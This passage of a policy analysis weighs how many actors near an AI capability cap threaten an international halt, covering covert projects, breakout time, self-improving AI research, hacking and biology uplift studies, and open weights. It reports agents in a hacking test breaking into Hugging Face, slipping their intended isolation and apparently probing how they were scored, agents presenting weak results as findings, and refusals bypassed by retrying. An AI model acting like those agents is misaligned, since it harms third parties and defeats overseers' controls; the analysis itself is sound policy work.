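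The difference grows as the stock of chips grows. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents, a search that found 98.5% of them would miss 1.5 million, five times as many as it would miss today. Inspectors would have to find 99.9% to rule out a hidden stock of 100,000. This is a reason to start early and limit chip production, as MIRI proposes, at least for a halt with a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret government sites probably do not exist yet, but that states may build them once they appreciate the stakes. The AI Futures Project also prefers an early start, because it considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins when AI is already speeding up its own development.

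### How long a project must stay hidden

A smaller project is harder to notice, but it has to stay hidden for longer. A run that takes five months on 100,000 chips would take two years on 20,000. That would give other states more time to detect the project, in addition to the time it spent assembling the chips. A technician might come forward, or an auditor might find a discrepancy in the sales records. Better methods also reduce the time available for detection, since they shorten the run as well as reducing the number of chips needed.

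A state that already had large declared data centres could expel the inspectors and break the cap openly. A site with 800,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the largest published training run in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their detection methods do not prevent an open violation. They rely instead on sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. They want chips concentrated in a few known places partly so that other states could disable them quickly.

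## How a crowd at the cap could lead someone to exceed it

The spread of capability can also weaken a halt indirectly, even while it still takes tens of thousands of chips to train a system above the cap. Systems at the cap could help researchers find methods for exceeding it. A state with many equals in AI may see more reason to break a deal than one far ahead or far behind.

### AI systems as research staff

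If systems at the cap can do AI research, everyone who has one can use it to do more research. Leading AI companies expect AI systems to do this work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that Anthropic published a post in June titled *When AI Builds Itself*. In July OpenAI advertised that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped post-train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, a document on abilities and risks, does not mention that help.

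Kirgis and colleagues got weaker results in their own test, which used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself on a computer. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a further allowance for chips, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

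The agents did all the engineering without help, but their research judgement was poor. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had put together themselves and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

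Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew a machine had written what they were grading, and stronger models already exist. The test is also weak evidence about the kind of research that would most directly threaten a halt. A program can check whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less compute, and agents do best on tasks a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small models. Agents may therefore be able to find many small gains in efficiency long before they can invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

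Even this would help a covert project, because agents could replace many of the engineers who might otherwise report it. The project would still need a few people with good judgement.

Whether AI research by AI systems could accelerate without outside help depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better methods make systems more capable, and more capable systems find better methods. Suppose that methods become 1% more efficient while human labour and training compute stay the same. If the flow of further improvements then rises by more than 1%, progress keeps speeding up by itself. The condition is

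(effect of existing methods on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on new discoveries) × (effect of methods on capability) > 1,

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. The first term has historically been below 1, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. The second would have to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 15% gain compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, and a 9% gain to a 2.4-fold increase. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been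 rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A capability cap would stop the loop for everyone who complied, because they could not lawfully use better methods to build a more capable system. A compute cap would not stop it, since lawful runs of the same size would keep producing better AI researchers. For anyone who exceeded a capability cap, the whole loop would resume, with better methods producing better AI researchers, which would then find still better methods.

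Having more holders adds less research labour than one might expect, because the number of AI systems that can do research at once depends on the chips available to run them. Dividing the same chips among more owners doesn't increase that number. Testing new methods also takes compute, though many past inventions needed little. Actors with large computing resources would therefore get most of the research that systems at the cap produce.

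### Limits on using models

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft doesn't fully deal with this problem. It focuses on training and is meant to stop development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for such a system range from 2028 to 2033. They write that if a system could already do a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, because it could find methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. They add that such controls would be more invasive.

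An inspector may be able to tell whether chips are training a model without seeing users' queries. But to find out whether a model is designing a better training method, someone has to look at the model's work, which may resemble ordinary programming. Cloud companies could watch for such work in large data centres, though this would reduce their customers' privacy.

Nobody could easily do the same on small private clusters. MIRI's draft leaves up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored, and a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors to train but can run on about eight. The strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, now need more than that, but weaker ones fit.

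The number of actors matters more for controlling the use of models than for research output. One small cluster contributes little research, but inspectors must watch every cluster that can run a model. If developers had already published the parameters of a model at the cap, inspectors would have to do this from the first day of the halt.

### Breakout time and the number who might try

Breakout time is the time between an actor starting to break the halt and having a system above the cap. Other states have to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. Much of it is training time, which equals the compute a run needs divided by the speed of the chips. Suppose a clearly better system takes 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest published run. With today's methods, 800,000 H100s would finish in about 36 days, 100,000 in nine and a half months, and 16 in 5,000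 years.

An actor that starts below the cap has to reach the cap before exceeding it. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute took about two years to match the old frontier. After catching up, it would only need to take the last step past the cap. Under a capability cap, all the progress before that step is lawful and gives no warning. MIRI's draft would give more warning, because it bans new training runs well below the frontier.

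As more actors reach this position, the chance that at least one of them tries grows quickly. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of breaking the halt in a given year, the chance that somebody does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, an arbitrary figure, the results are:

| Actors | Chance that at least one tries within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
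| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

In reality the actors' decisions would affect one another. Effective enforcement would discourage all of them, while one violation could lead to several more. Actors would also disagree about how dangerous the next system would be, and the one that takes the danger least seriously is the most likely to build it. A larger group is more likely to include an actor that considers the danger small enough to go ahead.

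An attempt to exceed the cap matters only if it succeeds. Suppose five states with large data centres each have a 1% chance of trying in a given year and an even chance of finishing before anyone stops them. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 2.5%. For a thousand owners of small clusters, equally likely to try but with one chance in ten thousand of succeeding, it is only 0.1%. If better methods raised their odds of success to one in a hundred, it would be 9.5%, nearly four times the figure for the five states. So for now most of the risk comes from the few with large compute, but it could shift to the many with small clusters without anybody becoming more willing to cheat.

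### Does parity calm a race or restart it?

Plan A would deliberately increase the number of actors at the frontier, which *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists as one of the plan's four principles. Publishing all research would also weaken the commercial motive to race. Competitors could quickly copy any invention, so they wouldn't need to rush to catch up, and a small advance wouldn't stay profitable for long.

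That argument is convincing as long as a lead is short and not very useful. A lead of a few months in a steadily advancing industry is hardly worth sanctions or a military strike. But if AI research sped itself up, a lead of a few weeks could be decisive. Forethought warns that under Plan A, a single project that secretly set off a runaway burst of progress might have superintelligence within a week. Any state that feared this would be tempted to move first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration. Parity would therefore probably be calmer now than after a few more years of progress.

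Having more rivals can make a state more afraid of a violation, even if none of them intends to cheat. A state that sees a 1% chance each year that its only rival will break the halt may accept that risk. With twenty such rivals, the chance that at least one breaks it in a given year is 18%, and waiting looks much less safe. But this calculation should include only rivals with enough compute to finish before others intervene.

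Parity may also be hard to agree on. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Forethought adds that if Plan A's deal later broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed than it is today. It still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

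Plan A relies on a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to deter cheating. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other could cut off that permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

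Forethought doubts that the victim of a violation would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. Mutual destruction would leave only stored chips, split according to each country's share before the deal, with 80% for the United States and 8% for China. China would then be further behind in compute, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

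A third power makes the threat harder to arrange. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Europe and China could also break the deal together. One more actor with large compute is enough to cause this problem, regardless of how many small developers there are.

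### A full stop or a slow advance

A hidden project gains a larger advantage when nobody else is advancing. Suppose a project starts at the cap and improves its methods enough to multiply its effective compute by 1.5 each year. After ten years, its best system is equivalent to one built with 58 times the compute the cap allows. If everyone else has complied with a full halt, the project is ahead by that entire factor. If the lawful frontier has instead doubled each year, it is at about 1,000 times its old level, and the hidden project is far behind.

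The AI Futures Project uses this kind of reasoning to argue for Plan A. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else. A member of the team has suggested that under a full shutdown, even 100,000 chips might bring a real strategic advantage, because a project could spend the 2030s improving its methods while others made no progress.

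But an open advance also helps the hidden project. One of the plan's authors estimates that if companies publish all their training methods, covert projects could use about 38% of total progress. Strict secrecy would reduce that to 7%, but outside researchers would then learn almost nothing about the safety of the systems. A slow advance also brings lawful systems closer to the danger level, wherever that is, and the hidden project loses its lead only because everyone else has moved closer to that level too.

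The AI Futures Project treats a full shutdown as a serious alternative to Plan A and grants that it might even be better. The same author who estimated the leaks puts the chance of a very good future at 95% after ten years of Plan A if governments carry it out well, 50% after a ten-year slowdown that relies on compute caps alone, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements, and they compare a well-run version of the author's own plan with a crude version of the alternative.

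A discovery that sharply reduced the compute needed for superintelligence could upset either approach. In the discussion of the plan, one commenter proposes that American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories and keep such discoveries from the public. Another replies that both governments would then have the method and could each run it in secret. The deal would be stable only if each government refused to use the method, even knowing that the other might be using it undetected. Keeping the method from everyone else would not solve this, because the two governments would still have enough compute to use it and break the deal.

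### Open collapse and secret cheating

Plan A treats the open collapse of a deal as a larger risk than secret cheating. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years. A second puts the chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20%. Spread evenly over the decade, these come to about 7% and 2% a year. The second author thinks a successful covert project would lead to outcomes about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse would, which is too small a difference to reverse the ranking.

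A limit can end without anyone cheating. AI Impacts points out that a limit might expire without being extended, a court might strike it down, or voters and leaders might change their minds. A foreign breakthrough might also frighten a government into resuming development. For these reasons, AI Impacts recommends planning for what follows a limit, and prefers a limit that rises gradually over one that ends all at once.

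Fear of a covert project could itself bring down the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of such a project against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Unreliable detection could therefore endanger the agreement even if nobody was running a covert project. For example, smuggled chips that inspectors could not trace might persuade a government that its rival had already started one.

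Whether the halt collapses depends almost entirely on the United States and China. If a small country with a few hundred chips withdrew, the other members could put pressure on it and carry on, but they would have little reason to stay if either of the two large powers left. A growing number of developers at the cap would therefore matter mainly if it convinced Washington or Beijing that they could no longer control what was happening.

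### How far a defector could leap

If chips and methods accumulate during a halt, the first actor to resume development might advance very quickly. In two simple scenarios described by AI Impacts, developers either jump to where they would have been without the pause or resume at their old pace from where they stopped. Suppose the stock of chips doubles and methods become three times as efficient each year for five years. The first large run after the halt could then use 32 times as many chips, with methods 243 times as efficient, equivalent to nearly 8,000 times the old compute. If progress instead resumed at its old pace, the first system after the halt would be only an ordinary step ahead of the last one before it.

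AI Impacts expects something in between. Developers learn from each run how to make the next one work, so jumping several sizes at once would probably waste compute. Progress also normally brings in revenue, investment and talented researchers, and a halt would cut off much of that. Methods tried only on small models might work less well on large ones.

Plan A would leave a defector with an unusually large amount of compute and published methods to use. Growth in compute would make a runaway burst of progress 25 times faster by 2033 and, Forethought estimates, about 600 times faster by 2040. A burst that would have lasted a year might take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Companies would also have published methods that the consortium of states had judged too dangerous to use, and a defector could adopt them almost at once.

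A reader of Forethought's post objects that some steps take time however many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more compute doesn't produce the result sooner. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of the year. The burst would then take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. That is much slower than Forethought fears, and seven more years of accumulating chips would make little difference. But the burst might still be too fast for governments to investigate, negotiate and respond.

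Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which states would ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If that turned out to be a mistake, they could still add compute later, whereas few governments would agree to destroy data centres and factories they had already built. But methods leak to small projects more easily than chips do. A halt that freezes the chip supply therefore limits how far a large defector can suddenly advance, but it cannot by itself stop small projects from gradually approaching the cap.

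## What many actors at the cap could do

A halt restricts the training of better systems, so a criminal who uses an existing system to attack a hospital does not violate the halt. The risk from many people having systems at the cap depends on what those systems can already do and who would use them. The evidence differs between hacking, biological weapons and systems that act without permission.

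### Hacking

AISI measures models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One of them, The Last Ones, tests the 32-step attack on a company network that open-weight models had only partly completed. The attack runs from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of those tasks before April 2025.

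In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend.

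These networks were easy targets. The models started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and the models faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a further objection from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can watch for misuse and cut off users, which nobody could do if its parameters were public.

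The best open models were four to seven months behind on hacking in AISI's July tests. AISI and CAISI have since tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model set a record for open models but was far behind the leading American ones at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

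Attacks of this kind are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a range at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an open model that cost as much to run as GLM-5.2 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each completed attack would cost about $150 and replace 20 hours of expert work.

Spread therefore adds a lot of risk in hacking, because it could give capable models to the many criminals who have a reason to attack hospitals or power grids but lack the skill. The few companies that hold the strongest models have little reason to make such attacks, and they can watch their customers. A halt would not completely stop the danger from growing, because models did better when AISI let them generate more text per attempt, and they were still improving at the highest limit it tried. An attacker could pay for even more text per attempt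 without training a model.

### Biological weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. An attacker would also need practical skill, which is harder to get from a text conversation.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help with hands-on biology work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a lab to attempt five tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could use AI. That half had the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally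 block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and assessors did not know who had used AI.

On the main measure, 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and got further through most of the procedures. Models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

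With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence therefore counts against a very large benefit but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models have improved since the trial and people may learn to use them better. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

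AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of such tasks as novices with only the internet. Earlier studies were too small to compare easily with either result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives eight to ten participants as an example of their size.

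Developers' assessments of their newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that its newer models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot confirm or refute this, because it tested older models with beginners.

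A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. The spread of cheaper AI matters more for groups with some money and training that now have to get past a company's safeguards. On current evidence, it raises the risk of a hacking attack more than that of a biological attack, but a single successful biological attack could kill far more people.

A halt on general AI would also leave specialised biological tools largely untouched. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar programs could be important in designing weapons. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in four to five hours. The run would use a hundredth of the compute at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

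### Systems that act without permission

AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

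The breach shows that existing systems can go far beyond their instructions. It is weaker evidence that the spread of capability is dangerous, because the agents belonged to one of the world's richest developers, and the breach could have happened even if only a few developers had such systems.

If more actors had systems at the cap, such an incident would have more chances to happen, and some of these actors would supervise their systems less closely than a large company does. A small company might not notice that its agents had attacked someone, or might notice and not report it. But running 1,200 agents at once takes many chips, so the owner of a small cluster could not easily cause an incident of this size. For now, most of the risk of large unauthorised actions comes from those with large data centres, even if others reach the cap.

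### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for fearing a dangerous technology that many people hold. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. Somebody would probably have used one, and no government could have stopped everyone who might try.

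His argument relies on three features of the present world: governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve the most serious global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Under these conditions, giving many people cheap destructive power is enough for catastrophe, even if none of them is especially talented or backed by a state.

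Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. That would be 800 of the world's eight billion people. If only 100 people had the means and they were a random sample, the chance that any of them would do it is about 1 in 100,000. The number of people with the means therefore matters a great deal if each can do enormous damage alone, and much less if each can do only a little.

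If systems at the cap already gave people this kind of power, a halt could end in catastrophe even if no one exceeded the cap. The tests above don't show that they do. The networks that Mythos Preview took over were undefended, and models from mid-2025 barely helped beginners in a laboratory. But tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may discover some only after a model is widely available.

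Bostrom's proposed remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, which at the extreme could mean watching everybody all the time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that trying indefinitely to keep dangerous AI from spreading would be both ineffective and harmful to freedom. She distinguishes policies that aim to control the frontier, which takes enormous amounts of compute to reach, from policies that aim to control access to a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year after somebody first achieves it.

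Toner compares the second aim to nuclear controls in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls have worked, to the extent they have, because bombs need enriched uranium, which states can track. Even so, those controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

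A halt pursues the first aim, so Toner's objection does not count against it directly. Preventing misuse at the cap falls under the second aim. A government could therefore stop anyone from building a system above the cap while steadily losing control over who has systems at the cap.

### Defending without a better model

Without a halt, the companies that first discover a dangerous capability usually have a better model by the time others get that capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest they may be able to use this lead for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. The companies may not do this unprompted, so governments might have to hire them. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a defender with a six-month lead has a model that can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the attacker's model can.

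A halt would gradually remove that lead, because followers, including some attackers, would catch up with leaders who had stopped at the cap. Pilz and colleagues make a related point, though not about defence during a halt. They argue that in fields where models are close to a performance ceiling, the defender has little or no advantage in quality, so the outcome depends largely on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

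Defenders would still have an advantage in quantity because, as Pilz and colleagues note, a large developer can run many more copies of a model than a small attacker can. That should help them against hacking, where more computation finds more flaws. A software company could have a model at the cap check every new program before release, with access to source code that outsiders often lack. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the company missed, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

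Quantity helps less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable program for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker program helped to design. They also point out that AI defences might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human. After the Hugging Face breach, giving agents that freedom on a hospital's network looks like a considerable risk in itself.

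### Time to adapt

Losing the lead might matter less if a halt gave defenders enough time. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is much the same as Heim and Pilz's critical period, the time from a capability's discovery until it spreads widely. For hacking, AISI's estimates imply a buffer of only four to seven months, although the strongest models from April may take longer to match.

Much of the preparation Toner suggests doesn't need a better model than the attacker's. Governments could help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens and detecting outbreaks sooner. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the kind of effort required.

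*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also favours this kind of preparation. It argues that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also prevents beneficial uses. Adaptation instead aims to reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

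A halt would let defenders prepare for a fixed level of AI capability. Suppose that securing a country's critical systems takes three years, that open models stay six months behind, and that the 4.7-month doubling continues, which AISI does not predict. Without a halt, attackers after three years would have models that could complete hacking tasks about 80 times as long as today's best models can, and defenders would have models that could complete tasks 200 times as long. With a halt, both would have models at the level of today's best. Defenders would have lost a 2.4-fold lead, but the security they had spent three years building would face roughly the attacks they had designed it for.

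This looks like a good trade in hacking, where a repaired flaw stays repaired. It would be a worse one if people found ways to get much more out of existing models, for example by giving them better tools. A cap on training would not prevent new techniques from suddenly making models already in circulation far better at hacking, a possibility Toner mentions.

A halt also would not help much at the start. The capabilities the best models have on its first day would reach other people months later, long before a three-year security programme had finished. Scher and colleagues make this point about hacking in general. They accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical systems, but expect a period in which models can attack those systems before they have all been secured.

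Their stronger objection is that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may favour the attacker however long defenders have to prepare. More time wouldn't help if no defence could ever work at an acceptable cost. But even in biology, the balance depends on more than each side's AI models. A beginner who can't buy the necessary DNA is less dangerous, even with a model's help, and stocks of protective equipment would limit the damage from an outbreak. These measures might make attacks rarer and less deadly even if attackers kept the advantage.

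Scher and colleagues were answering people who would rather adapt than halt. Superintelligence might make possible some of the threats they have in mind, such as advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, and a lasting halt would prevent those. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to halt early, before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by being used.

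Toner is not confident that adaptation will work. She is most pessimistic about it if several new dangers arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. A halt would make that less likely by stopping new capabilities while people dealt with the existing ones. She also excludes the risk of an AI takeover from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

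### Releasing weights

How quickly a capability spreads depends heavily on whether its developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses all of these options once the weights are public. People can then copy the model, share it and run it unmonitored on private computers.

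A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. The training is also incomplete even before anyone alters the model. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

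A halt could also do little about models already released, such as Beam. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its initial training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the limit in MIRI's draft. The draft would ban training another model on that scale, but inspectors could not recall the existing copies of Beam.

The timing of a release could therefore matter more than years of cheaper training. If a developer publishes a model at the cap before a halt begins, everyone with suitable hardware can run it from the first day. If nobody does, the owner of sixteen H100s would have to train one, which would become possible after about seven years if methods improve threefold a year, or a little under three years if they improve 20-fold. A ban on publishing the strongest models could thus extend the adaptation buffer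 for small actors from months to years.

The ban would have to cover every developer able to reach the cap, because a single release would make a model at the cap widely available. A handful of companies can stay within months of the frontier, far fewer than the people who could download a model. But several of these companies have built their business on open weights and would need a strong reason to stop releasing them.

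Companies would also have to keep their model weights secret for decades. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal them. Normally, a stolen model is out of date within a year or so. During a halt, it would remain as capable as any lawful model, so thieves would have more reason to steal one.

Restricting releases has real drawbacks. Open models let a hospital or a bank run AI on its own computers without sending private data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Researchers also use them to study safety, and AISI relies on them for some of its work. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving weights only to responsible researchers, which would preserve some of that research but not the uses by organisations such as hospitals and banks.

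Toner opposes permanent restrictions but supports the current practice, where the strongest models stay private and open equivalents follow later. During a halt, governments could delay the open releases until defences were ready. A developer could wait without a newer model making its own obsolete. For weights that are already public, governments could only restrict the other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment or enough chips to run the model.

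## Which is the greater danger: many actors at the cap or a few above it

Governments can try to limit how many people have systems at the cap, for example by delaying open releases, and they can try to stop anyone from exceeding it. Both efforts draw on the same limited money, inspectors and influence over other states. Which effort deserves more depends on how many actors of each kind there are, how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, and whether humanity could recover.

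### Putting numbers on the comparison

The formula for the chance that somebody breaks the halt also applies to catastrophes. If N independent actors at the cap each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For M actors above the cap, each with a chance q, it is 1 − (1 − q)^M. When both chances are small, they are approximately N × p and M × q, so the group with the larger product is the greater danger.

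The numbers of actors and their yearly chances in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the comparison works.

| Actors | Yearly chance for each | At least one catastrophe within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above the cap | 1 in 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 at the cap | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10,000 at the cap | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 at the cap | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
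| 1,000 at the cap | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If each of the thousand actors at the cap has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, together they are about a third as dangerous as the three above it. They become the greater danger if there are more than about 3,000 of them, or if the yearly chance for each is above about 3 in 100,000.

Inspectors could probably estimate the number of actors to within a factor of ten, but nobody has measured p or q, and either could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Tests of hacking and laboratory skills measure what a system can do, but not how many of its owners would use it to kill people. If p is one in a million, the thousand holders are one-thirtieth as dangerous as the three violators. If p is one in ten thousand, they are three times as dangerous. N can also rise suddenly, because publishing one model's weights would turn everyone with suitable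 hardware into a holder.

The 3.0% applies only if three actors have already exceeded the cap. If enforcement limits this to one year in ten, the average risk from violators falls to 0.3% a year, and the thousand holders become the larger danger. That could justify spending additional money on preventing misuse, but it would not justify relaxing the enforcement that keeps the risk from violators low.

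### When everyone runs the same models

The formula assumes that one actor's catastrophe is independent of another's. This is a fair approximation for terrorists who plan separately, but a poor one for accidents and for systems that turn against their owners, because thousands of holders would be running copies of the same few models.

In the extreme case, a hidden flaw makes either all thousand copies fail at once or none. Each holder's chance of a failure is still 1 in 100,000 a year, but the chance that at least one copy fails is now also 1 in 100,000, instead of 1%. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases, but assuming independence overstates that chance and understates how many copies could fail together. If a country could contain one rogue system but not a thousand, identical copies could turn a manageable accident into a disaster.

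Misuse is also partly correlated across actors. Once somebody posts a way around a model's safeguards, p rises on the same day for everyone who has that model.

Having many developers would reduce this problem if their models failed in different ways. Plan A relies on this to some extent. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the most capable systems did. But Plan A would also have companies publish their training methods, and trailing developers already train their models on the leaders' outputs, so a system and its monitor might share a flaw.

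### Where the cap lies

The chances in the table also depend on how close the cap is to the danger level.

If the cap is well below the danger level, no system at the cap could take over, however many copies exist, though more holders would mean more misuse. An actor slightly above the cap would add no takeover risk either, but it might go further or prompt others to follow.

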